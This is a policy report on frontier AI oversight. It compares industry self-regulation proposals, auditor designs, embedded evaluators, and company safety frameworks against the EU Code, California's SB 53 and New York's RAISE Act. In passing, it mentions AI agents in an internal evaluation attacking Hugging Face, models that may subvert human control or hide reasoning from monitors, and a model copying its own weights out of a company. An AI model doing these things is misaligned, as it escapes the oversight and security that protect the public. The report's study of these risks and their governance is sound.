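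Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted a federal supervisor, but Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, explains that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies' planned Authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would also test models itself, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ*, which relayed The Information's report, and no one had set out its enforcement powers.

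The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December there was no public sign of a launch, and the supervised versions had made no progress either. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column, reported no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay.

Without compulsory membership or a supervisor, the Authority would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA. Its members could agree by contract to pay fines, but a company facing a large one could leave. The Authority would also lack FINRA's protection from antitrust law. Thomas notes that FINRA can legally coordinate competing firms because Congress put the arrangement into statute. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise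 of safety. As a stopgap, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement exempt from antitrust liability.

### Two industries that tried it

After part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in March 1979, a presidential commission urged the American nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. That December, the country's nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. Teams that include staff from other companies' plants visit each plant roughly every two years and rate it. INPO does not publish the ratings, but it presents them to the operators' chief executives as a group, so executives with badly run plants are identified in front of their peers.

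The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) cannot fine an operator or close a plant. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees attributes its influence mainly to the operators' shared risk. An accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, so every operator had a stake in how the worst one behaved. The industry's mutual insurer also considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. In 2010 INPO's president, James Ellis, told the commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had seven automatic shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none.

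These figures cannot show how much of the improvement was due to INPO, because every operator belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission became stricter over the same period. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO had criticised the management for years with little success. The Commission shut the plant in 1987 after learning that control room staff had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. INPO's criticism seems to have carried much more weight once the regulator had closed the plant.

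The American chemical industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to accept codes of practice on pollution, transport and safety. In the early years, no outsiders checked whether members followed the codes, and the association expelled nobody for ignoring them.

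*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used federal records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 to compare the programme's members with other American chemical companies, allowing for each plant's size, line of business and the toxicity of its releases. Members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the programme's reputation without doing what it requires. Members were not a random sample of the industry, so some unrecorded difference could explain part of the gap. But *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), which used different methods, also found that members' plants polluted about 16% more than comparable plants.

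The same two economists found a more favourable result for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they estimated that Responsible Care cut the likelihood of an accident at a member's plant by more than two thirds. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours.

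Self-regulation in AI might follow the same pattern. A developer whose agents break into another company is publicly embarrassed and damages the whole industry's reputation, so its rivals have good reason to press it to improve. They have less reason to do so when nobody can trace a harm to a particular model. Even for visible accidents, the nuclear operators' institute had the backing of a strict regulator and an insurer, which the Standards Authority would lack at first.

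### Delay, the Constitution and independence

David Sacks, Trump's adviser, has warned against a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. The worry is reasonable, because a month's wait is a serious disadvantage in a close race, and a backlog would lengthen the wait. But Kahn reports that Sacks saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation.

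A body with its own income can hire more testers when the queue grows, whereas an agency has to ask Congress for money. Thomas says a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, far above any civil service salary. Updates to a benchmark could take effect at once, as FINRA's minor rule changes do. Waiting for tests would also hurt a developer less if its competitors had to wait too. None of this guarantees speed, so Congress might still want a deadline after which a company could release its model, although this would occasionally let an untested model through.

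Sacks has also complained that the fixed costs of Amodei's plans for regulation do not suit the many small custom models that businesses use. Thomas's July design would avoid most of these costs by covering only companies with a model trained using at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the computing threshold California also uses. Safety advocates reply that small models can be dangerous too, since users can download them and remove their safeguards.

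Under the constitutional doctrine of private nondelegation, Congress cannot hand government power to a private body unless a public agency stays in control. In 2022, a federal appeals court ruled against the private authority that Congress had created for horse racing because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power within weeks, but courts still disagree about the authority's enforcement powers. In 2024, another appeals court barred FINRA from expelling a firm, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

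Thomas's design takes account of this doctrine. The supervising agency would have to approve every rule, could enforce the rules itself and would hear appeals. After the Alpine decision, the organisation might also need the agency's agreement before barring a developer from the market. The purely private Standards Authority avoids the problem only because it would have no government power.

A strong supervisor creates a different risk, because a president who disliked one developer could use the agency to put pressure on the self-regulatory organisation. Thomas writes that the president has been able to dismiss the leaders of independent agencies at will since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Thomas relies on the organisation's board to resist such pressure. Its members would serve for more than four years, only the board could remove them, and the law would let the agency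 rewrite rules only on certain subjects.

The board would also have to be independent of the companies, which is harder because they provide the money and much of the expertise. The Council on Foreign Relations compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they sold, so an agency that gave a low rating could lose a customer. FINRA's safeguard is a board with 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. The Council warns of "composition drift", in which the public governors gradually acquire conflicts of interest.

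FINRA's record gives this concern some support. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former FINRA head of enforcement, who said fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, found at least 13 that qualified.

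Thomas proposes several defences. Independent board members would outnumber industry members by two or three, and a new independent member would need majority support from both groups, which should exclude industry loyalists and people the industry would refuse to work with. A charge on computing providers would fund the organisation, and the providers would pass it on to all their customers, so no single developer could threaten the budget. The supervising agency could demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline and impose its own if the organisation's proposal was inadequate.

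The double vote still gives industry members a veto over the people who are supposed to restrain them. A few developers could use that veto quite easily, because there are perhaps a dozen of them, compared with FINRA's 3,000 firms. The Council on Foreign Relations would go further by separating the funding. Industry could pay for shared testing equipment, but only neutral funds would pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean.

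FINRA's experience also offers little guidance on secrecy. As the Council on Foreign Relations points out, inspecting a brokerage firm has never produced information that was itself a national security asset. A test of a frontier model could easily do so. A body with early access to every frontier model would be an obvious target for spies. It would need close ties with intelligence agencies to protect what it learned, which would make its work harder for the public to see.

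### Auditors between company and state

A government can require each company to hire an independent auditor, which lets the government use private expertise without creating an industry body. *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal 2017) calls such an auditor a regulatory intermediary. The regulator sets a requirement, the auditor checks whether the company meets it, and the regulator acts on the auditor's report. The regulator saves money and gains skills it lacks, but it depends on an auditor whose income may come from the company being audited.

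In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues measured how that dependence affected pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers and the state regulator randomly selected some of 473 factories for a new system, in which the regulator assigned the auditors, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and factories in the new system cut their pollution.

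The experiment changed several things at once, so its results don't separate the effect of assigning the auditors from the effect of checking their work. Auditors of AI have no equivalent of a smokestack reading, which makes it harder to prove that a favourable report was wrong. That should give a company even more scope to look for a lenient auditor.

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 requires the kind of audit that California's legislators removed from SB 53. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 and combines duties similar to California's with independent audits of safety compliance, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Tam writes in *United States* that large developers must undergo these audits every year, starting in 2028.

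The word "compliance" suggests that the auditor checks whether a developer is following its obligations. A company with a weak safety framework could therefore probably pass, as it could under the White House Accord. The audits could still catch a broken promise like Birch's, which California's attorney general would probably learn of only if Birch or a whistleblower reported it.

#### California

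California legislators have proposed regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. Assembly Bill 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Under the version that the Assembly considered in 2025, auditors would have to enrol with the state and pay a fee before carrying out certain audits, and members of the public could report misconduct. The register would let companies and officials see who claims to be an auditor and whether anyone has complained, but it would not certify that an auditor is competent.

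The original 2025 text of Senate Bill 813 went further by offering developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage if an approved private body had certified their models. According to Thomas, by April 2026 the bill would have created a state commission to license "independent verification organisations" and set standards for them. Verification would be voluntary, and developers that obtained it would gain some protection from liability.

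Under SB 813, developers would have been the verifiers' customers, and a verifier that passed more models could expect more business. The commission could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it could recognise bad work. Thomas doubts that this can be done efficiently. He argues, about a similar proposal, that the supervisors would have to repeat the auditors' work by running their own tests to check the results. Verification was also voluntary, so a reckless developer could skip it.

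Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported on 18 November that Governor Newsom had brought forward laws to create an auditor registry and set standards for auditors. The registry law fits AB 1405, and the standards law at least resembles part of SB 813. The same day, Newsom published recommendations from a panel of four experts. One of the experts, Gillian Hadfield, had earlier worked with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark on a proposal for licensed private regulators that compete for customers.

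The panel wants California to license auditors and to revoke the licences of those who lack independence or technical skill, which suggests that existing laws do not go that far. It also wants to make testing by independent auditors compulsory, and asks the state to consider assigning auditors to companies. The Gujarat experiment is good evidence for state assignment, as is the testimony of Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will keep working with them. Companies would still pay the auditors, and a surcharge on the auditors' fees would help fund a public computing centre.

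From 7 December, legislators can introduce bills on these recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised quick action on incident reporting and on the power to shut models down, but his statement did not mention who should choose the auditors.

### What embedded evaluators have seen

An evaluator embedded in a company can look for problems that nobody anticipated, while a yearly audit can check only what someone has already written into a standard. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's reason, given in September, for admitting embedded evaluators. He wrote that Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

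Outsiders have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, argues that such a test could not have caught the problems behind the attack on Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. A model may do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Much also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and testers cannot learn this from the model alone. Apollo has since become an embedded evaluator, so it benefits from the argument, but the attack did come from agents in an internal evaluation.

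#### METR at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They started a month before Amodei's public pledge, so the pledge cannot have prompted their visit. According to METR, Anthropic showed them measurements from several stages of training, the computing power it devoted to each stage, test results for internal models, and forecasts for future ones. They also interviewed people at the company.

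METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the report most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe which important evidence was missing. But much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

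Anthropic's reason for secrecy is serious, because publishing a faster way to train models could worsen the race the evaluators were studying. It is also convenient, because secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead. A public regulator could partly solve this problem by reading the full evidence under a duty of confidentiality, as the EU's AI Office does with unredacted safety frameworks.

#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

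OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Depending on the assessment, they can see versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the responsible staff. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to test four claims:

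- Training did not reward models for subverting human control.
- Strong tests do not provoke them into doing so.
- They have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt.

Apollo plans two public reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms are fairly good at exposing concealment, but readers who learn of a refusal will still not know what OpenAI refused to confirm.

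In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on thezvi, Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of Sam Altman's September pledge to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access. OpenAI instead provides "some of the same internal resources" that its researchers use, depending on the needs of each assessment. The company presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hopes that this first phase will lead to fuller access.

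UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. But bank supervisors have a legal right to see the bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to change. METR and Apollo have only the access that AI companies agreed to give them, and neither can stop a training run.

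Legal powers are not always enough either. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review found that Fed supervisors had identified serious weaknesses at the bank but had not made it fix them quickly enough. A law on embedded evaluators would therefore also have to specify who must act on the evaluators' findings and how soon.

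## How closely company policies and laws now agree

Except for METR and Apollo, which have seen two developers from the inside, anyone comparing company policies with the law has to start from published documents. By late 2026, the published policies and laws agreed fairly closely on what a company should write down. They agreed much less on which dangers it should cover, and they set no common level of acceptable risk.

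### The texts side by side

The table compares three companies' own safety frameworks with the rules those companies face in Europe, in California and, from January 2027, in New York. It uses the 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025. It leaves out the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic wrote to comply with the new laws, because these naturally resemble the laws and would make the agreement look closer than it is.

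| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes by AI, loss of control | As SB 53 |
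| Trigger for duties | Capability or usage thresholds; a risk report every 3–6 months | High and Critical thresholds | Tracked and Critical capability levels | 10<sup>25</sup> operations in training, or designation by the Commission | 10<sup>26</sup> operations; most duties also need $500 million in revenue | As SB 53 |
| Testing before internal use | No fixed test; analysis within 30 days of finding a much riskier internal model | Safeguards during development at Critical | Safety review before large-scale use at some research thresholds | Lighter tests during development, full assessment before sale | No fixed test; regular summaries of any assessments go to the state | No fixed test; the framework must cover internal use |
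| Security of model weights | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections | Stricter controls from High upwards | Graded security levels | Must stop insiders and non-state attackers | Describe it and follow the description | Describe it in detail and follow the description |
| Outside evaluation | Required in one narrow case | Optional | Where required or appropriate | Required, with exceptions | Disclose any | Disclose any |
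| Deadline for reporting incidents to officials | None | None | None | 2 to 15 days | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are at risk |
| Who decides that a risk is acceptable | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership | An internal governance body | The company, which must justify its criteria to the AI Office | The company | The company |

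The last entry for Google DeepMind relies on a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms.

### Agreement on procedure

The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares passages from the Code and SB 53 with matching passages from twelve company policies. The company policies match both well on capability thresholds, though the Code, unlike SB 53, requires at least one measurable tier that the model has not yet reached. Eleven of the twelve companies had measures to protect model weights. All twelve had some form of oversight and a procedure for revising the policy.

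METR counted an element as present however vaguely a policy described it, so these figures mainly show agreement on which topics to cover. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine texts as they stood in June 2026. Six are American state bills, including SB 53, RAISE and the vetoed SB 1047. The others are the Code's safety chapter, the Seoul commitments and a proposal that Anthropic wrote for legislators. CSIS concludes that the texts agree on how to govern a model but not on what to govern. All nine would have developers write a safety framework, publish it in some form, and assess and reduce risks. They differ on which companies and models to cover, which risks to include and how large a catastrophe must be to count.

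CSIS doubts that the EU exported its approach. It points out that the same few companies, academics and campaign groups took part in most of these processes. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, for example, was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the California Working Group's report. CSIS also found that the state bills grew more alike as they lost their most controversial parts. None of the newer bills has a shutdown requirement, for instance. Some of the agreement therefore exists because legislators left out disputed provisions.

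The CSIS comparison is less informative about company policies than about laws, because the only text it includes from a single company is Anthropic's proposal for what the law should be. CSIS notes with surprise that this proposal has no security measures, although Anthropic's own policy does.

### One company under three sets of rules

Suppose that in 2027 Birch, the fictional developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, has signed the Code and sells its models in California, New York and Europe.

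#### Reporting an incident

If one of Birch's models escaped the company's control and killed someone, Birch would have 72 hours to tell New York, ten days to tell the EU's AI Office and 15 days to tell California. It would have to assemble the facts for New York first, so California's longer deadline would hardly help.

The Code's deadline is sometimes shorter than New York's. It allows only two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, METR's guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). If a thief copies Birch's weights and nobody is hurt, Birch must tell the AI Office within five days but need not tell California, because SB 53 counts stolen weights only when the theft leads to death or injury. Birch's staff therefore need to classify an incident correctly within hours, before they know much about it.

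A report written after three days will often be wrong about the cause, so the Code requires updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

#### Manipulation

Birch then finds that a new model is unusually good at persuading people. Under the Code, Birch must assess whether this could cause large-scale harm, for example in an election. SB 53 and RAISE do not cover manipulation, so Birch could skip the assessment if it released the model only in the United States. If it sells the same model everywhere, it will probably do one assessment for Europe, which will also benefit Americans.

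SB 53 makes a company's framework binding. If Birch used a single document for California and Europe, as OpenAI does, California's attorney general might be able to enforce promises about manipulation that Birch made only for the AI Office. A cautious lawyer would keep those promises vague to reduce that risk.

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework defined a Critical level of persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz quotes and rejects this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* on thezvi.

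#### Security and outside testing

The Code sets a minimum for security. Birch must protect its weights against criminals and other non-state attackers, and against insiders, including a model that tries to copy itself outside the company's systems. The two states only require Birch to describe its security measures and follow them. Since Birch has one set of weights to guard, the European minimum will usually apply everywhere.

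Google DeepMind moved close to this minimum in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by frontierrisk, explains that the company's new standard for misuse risks adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The change came less than four months before the Commission could start imposing fines. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the Code caused the change.

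The Code also specifies what outside evaluators need. Depending on the risk, this can include a version of the model with few safeguards and a view of its written reasoning. The Code recommends at least 20 business days of access before release. Neither state requires outside evaluation, but Californians will learn from Birch's SB 53 report about a test Birch commissioned for Europe.

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and the published version omits so much that a reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, its board and the trust that helps choose the board decide whether the omissions are that serious. The trust can also request a review in other cases.

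#### Internal use and smaller models

All three sets of rules are weak on models that only a company's staff use. None requires a company to pass a particular test before its staff start using a new model. OpenAI's compliance document covers internal use only "in some cases", for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Anthropic's 30 days start when the company determines that an internal model is significantly riskier than those it has already analysed in public. Its staff may have used the model for weeks by then.

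Birch's smaller models might fall under the European rules alone. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2026 that three models were above California's computing-power threshold and about fifteen were between the EU's threshold and California's. CSIS infers that California's law, SB 53, would cover only OpenAI and xAI. This is probably an undercount, because companies seldom publish how much computing power they use, and Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 even though none of its models is among the three. CSIS also says the law starts in January 2027, which is a year too late.

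### No common level of acceptable risk

An attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under SB 53 but would probably be too small to count as one under OpenAI's policy. Anthropic's policy addresses existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and the company states in a footnote that it deliberately did not adopt any legal definition. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths and also covers harms that can't be measured in deaths, such as violations of fundamental rights.

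The companies also define acceptable risk differently. OpenAI asks whether safeguards have sufficiently minimised the danger. Anthropic asks whether a model's benefits justify its risks. It may also argue that a model adds little to the danger that rivals' models already pose, though its board and the trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on this argument. Google DeepMind (2025) promises explicit decisions on whether a risk is acceptable. Two of these companies could therefore agree on all the facts about a model and still reach opposite decisions under their own policies.

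#### The same threshold with different baselines

Most company policies have a threshold for models that could help an unskilled person make a biological weapon, often in similar wording. METR's excerpts show that the policies use different baselines to judge that help. OpenAI compares it with the help available from 2021 tools, Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI, and Meta asks whether the model would "uniquely enable" an attack.

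In a hypothetical case, a novice succeeds 1% of the time with the tools of 2021, 5% with models that rivals already sell, and 6% with a new model. The new model makes success six times as likely as the 2021 tools did, which OpenAI could hardly ignore. But it adds only one percentage point to the success rate with rivals' models, so Meta could reasonably conclude that it enables nothing unique. If every developer measured its new models against its rivals' models, the total danger could grow a little with each release without any developer crossing a threshold.

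#### SaferAI's scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, measures how much the policies commit companies to do. It scores twelve companies from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Definite commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". At least two researchers checked every score after the first assessment.

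| Company | Score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Nvidia | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the companies could improve a great deal without inventing new practices. The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding: aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop these practices.

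All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. None expressed it as a combination of how severe a harm would be and how likely. SaferAI found no real company with a numerical limit like those in the example of Alder and Norland, so no one can calculate how far a company's limit is from a regulator's, or even from another company's.

These scores have limits. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. It scored Anthropic's May 2025 policy, so the 34% does not apply to the current version. It also rated whether a policy describes a process, but could not tell whether the process is good.

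### From text to practice

xAI's conduct in 2025 shows how little a document can reveal about a company's decisions. According to SaferAI, xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July the company released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded them. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI also released the model without a report on its tests, although it had promised to share such results. Someone who read only the final framework would find no conflict with the release.

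Even a company that keeps its thresholds usually judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, as OpenAI did with Astra. OpenAI's compliance document describes this as a holistic judgement on all the evidence. Weighing all the evidence is sensible because a single test can mislead, but it also makes it hard for an outsider to show that the company judged wrongly.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring what companies do than the comparisons of documents do. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. The July edition graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using the American grade-point scale, where 4.0 is an A. The indicators cover safety frameworks, risk assessment, current harms, governance, openness and preparation for existential risks. The last column of the table below is not part of the index.

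| Company | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework | Signed the Code's safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | No |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | Yes |

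Companies that signed the same European text received grades from C+ to F. Meta, which refused to sign, did better than two of the five signatories. Signing was therefore a poor predictor of a company's grade on this index, at least before enforcement began in August 2026. Part of the difference may arise because the institute's reviewers could not see everything companies gave the AI Office. SaferAI lists Mistral among the companies that had published no framework, but Mistral may have given one to the office.

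The ranking also depends on what the assessors count. SaferAI, which assessed only the frameworks, put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, whose policy relied more on discretionary phrases. The Future of Life Institute also counted many other things and put Google DeepMind well ahead. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the Institute's grades do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use.

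The institute's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but that is a much smaller commitment than promising to pause. By promising less, the companies brought their policies closer to SB 53, which never required companies to set conditions for halting development.

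#### What nobody has measured

Nobody has published a measure of how often developers run the tests their frameworks promise, or how consistently they act on the results. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute mostly have to rely on company disclosures, as did the study of the 2023 White House commitments. Anthropic promises a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own main procedures, but the review covers only that company and does not judge whether the resulting decisions were good. The AI Office can see more, but it has not published any findings about safety practice.

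Nobody can currently show whether SB 53 or the Code has made an AI catastrophe less likely. Such catastrophes are too rare to provide useful statistics, and most of the leading developers follow similar rules, so there is no comparison group.

A direct test of whether companies and regulators agree on risk would give several companies and a regulator the same results and compare what each would do. The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol came closest to such a test, and OpenAI and the government disagreed.

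Starting in 2027, California's emergency services office must publish yearly anonymised summaries of the incidents that developers report. These will provide some data on companies' practice, but they will be difficult to interpret because a rise in reports could mean that there are more accidents or that companies are reporting more honestly.

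## Conditions under which the approaches diverge

Five conditions help to explain why company policies and government rules come apart, as they did over GPT-5.6 Sol. Each one makes a claim that a real case could contradict:

1. Competition: a company weakens a safety promise when keeping it would let rivals without such a promise get ahead.
2. Other government aims: a government opposes a company's limits on a model when they restrict something the government itself wants to do.
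3. Political change: a new government quickly ends rules that its predecessor made by executive order, while company practices with other support continue.
4. Disagreement between governments: when governments dispute who may regulate, companies obey the rules that someone can enforce and campaign for the regulator they prefer.
5. Willingness to bind: the two sides part over legal force when companies want a rule that also binds their rivals and the government wants to keep its discretion.

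### Competition

In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, Anthropic wrote that if a model in training was at least as capable as one that needed "ASL-3" security, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". That standard was a set of protections against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers.

Version 3.0, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, has two lists of safeguards. The first covers what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals, such as keeping its ASL-3 protections. The second covers measures it thinks the whole industry should take, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights moved from Anthropic's own future commitments to the industry list.

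Anthropic still promises to delay its work in two situations. In the first, all its competitors at the frontier have strong safety measures and its own are weaker. In the second, it has a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second situation, it would delay until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk, or until it no longer believed it had "a significant lead". If the safeguards would take a year to build and a rival was five months behind, Anthropic could stop waiting within five months. Amodei has written that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the second promise may never require a long delay.

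Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in such promises "if competitors are blazing ahead".

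Another reason Anthropic gave in its announcement was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but even an extensive laboratory trial had not shown that the risk was high. The company also cited "an anti-regulatory political climate" and future safeguards that it could hardly build alone.

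Critics replied that Anthropic had abandoned a firm promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the change "massive" because the old policy had read as unconditional. Anthropic did introduce version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophe without adequate safeguards. But in a footnote, it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones.

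Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe the change as reversing Anthropic's starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead. They never thought a pause likely, but they argue that a real one would have been a credible warning to the public, whereas a report in which a company admits to a high risk while justifying a release will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will weaken their promises without adding anything in return.

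They nevertheless came to prefer the new version. Under the old one, a company that wanted to avoid pausing had a reason to argue that its model added little danger, or to avoid declaring that the model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic now has to publish regular risk reports, including on some models that only its staff use, and explain why it went ahead.

The case only partly supports the claim about competition. Anthropic admitted that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing and falling behind, so it was responding to competition that it expected. The ambiguous thresholds would have been a problem even for a company with no rivals. The timing also fits a less flattering explanation. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under version 2.2, crossing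 that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a written case that it had reduced the risks of misaligned models to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a higher one, though Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model.

Competition seems to weaken open-ended promises more reliably than it prevents short delays after something alarming has happened. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks in 2026, and OpenAI paused some of its internal work on Astra, although both companies were competing hard at the time. A company knows roughly how far a six-week delay will set it back, but it could lose its place in the industry if it promises to wait for safeguards that nobody has invented.

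### The government's other aims

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic wanted stricter limits than the government did. The dispute was about the company's usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with a model, rather than its safety framework.

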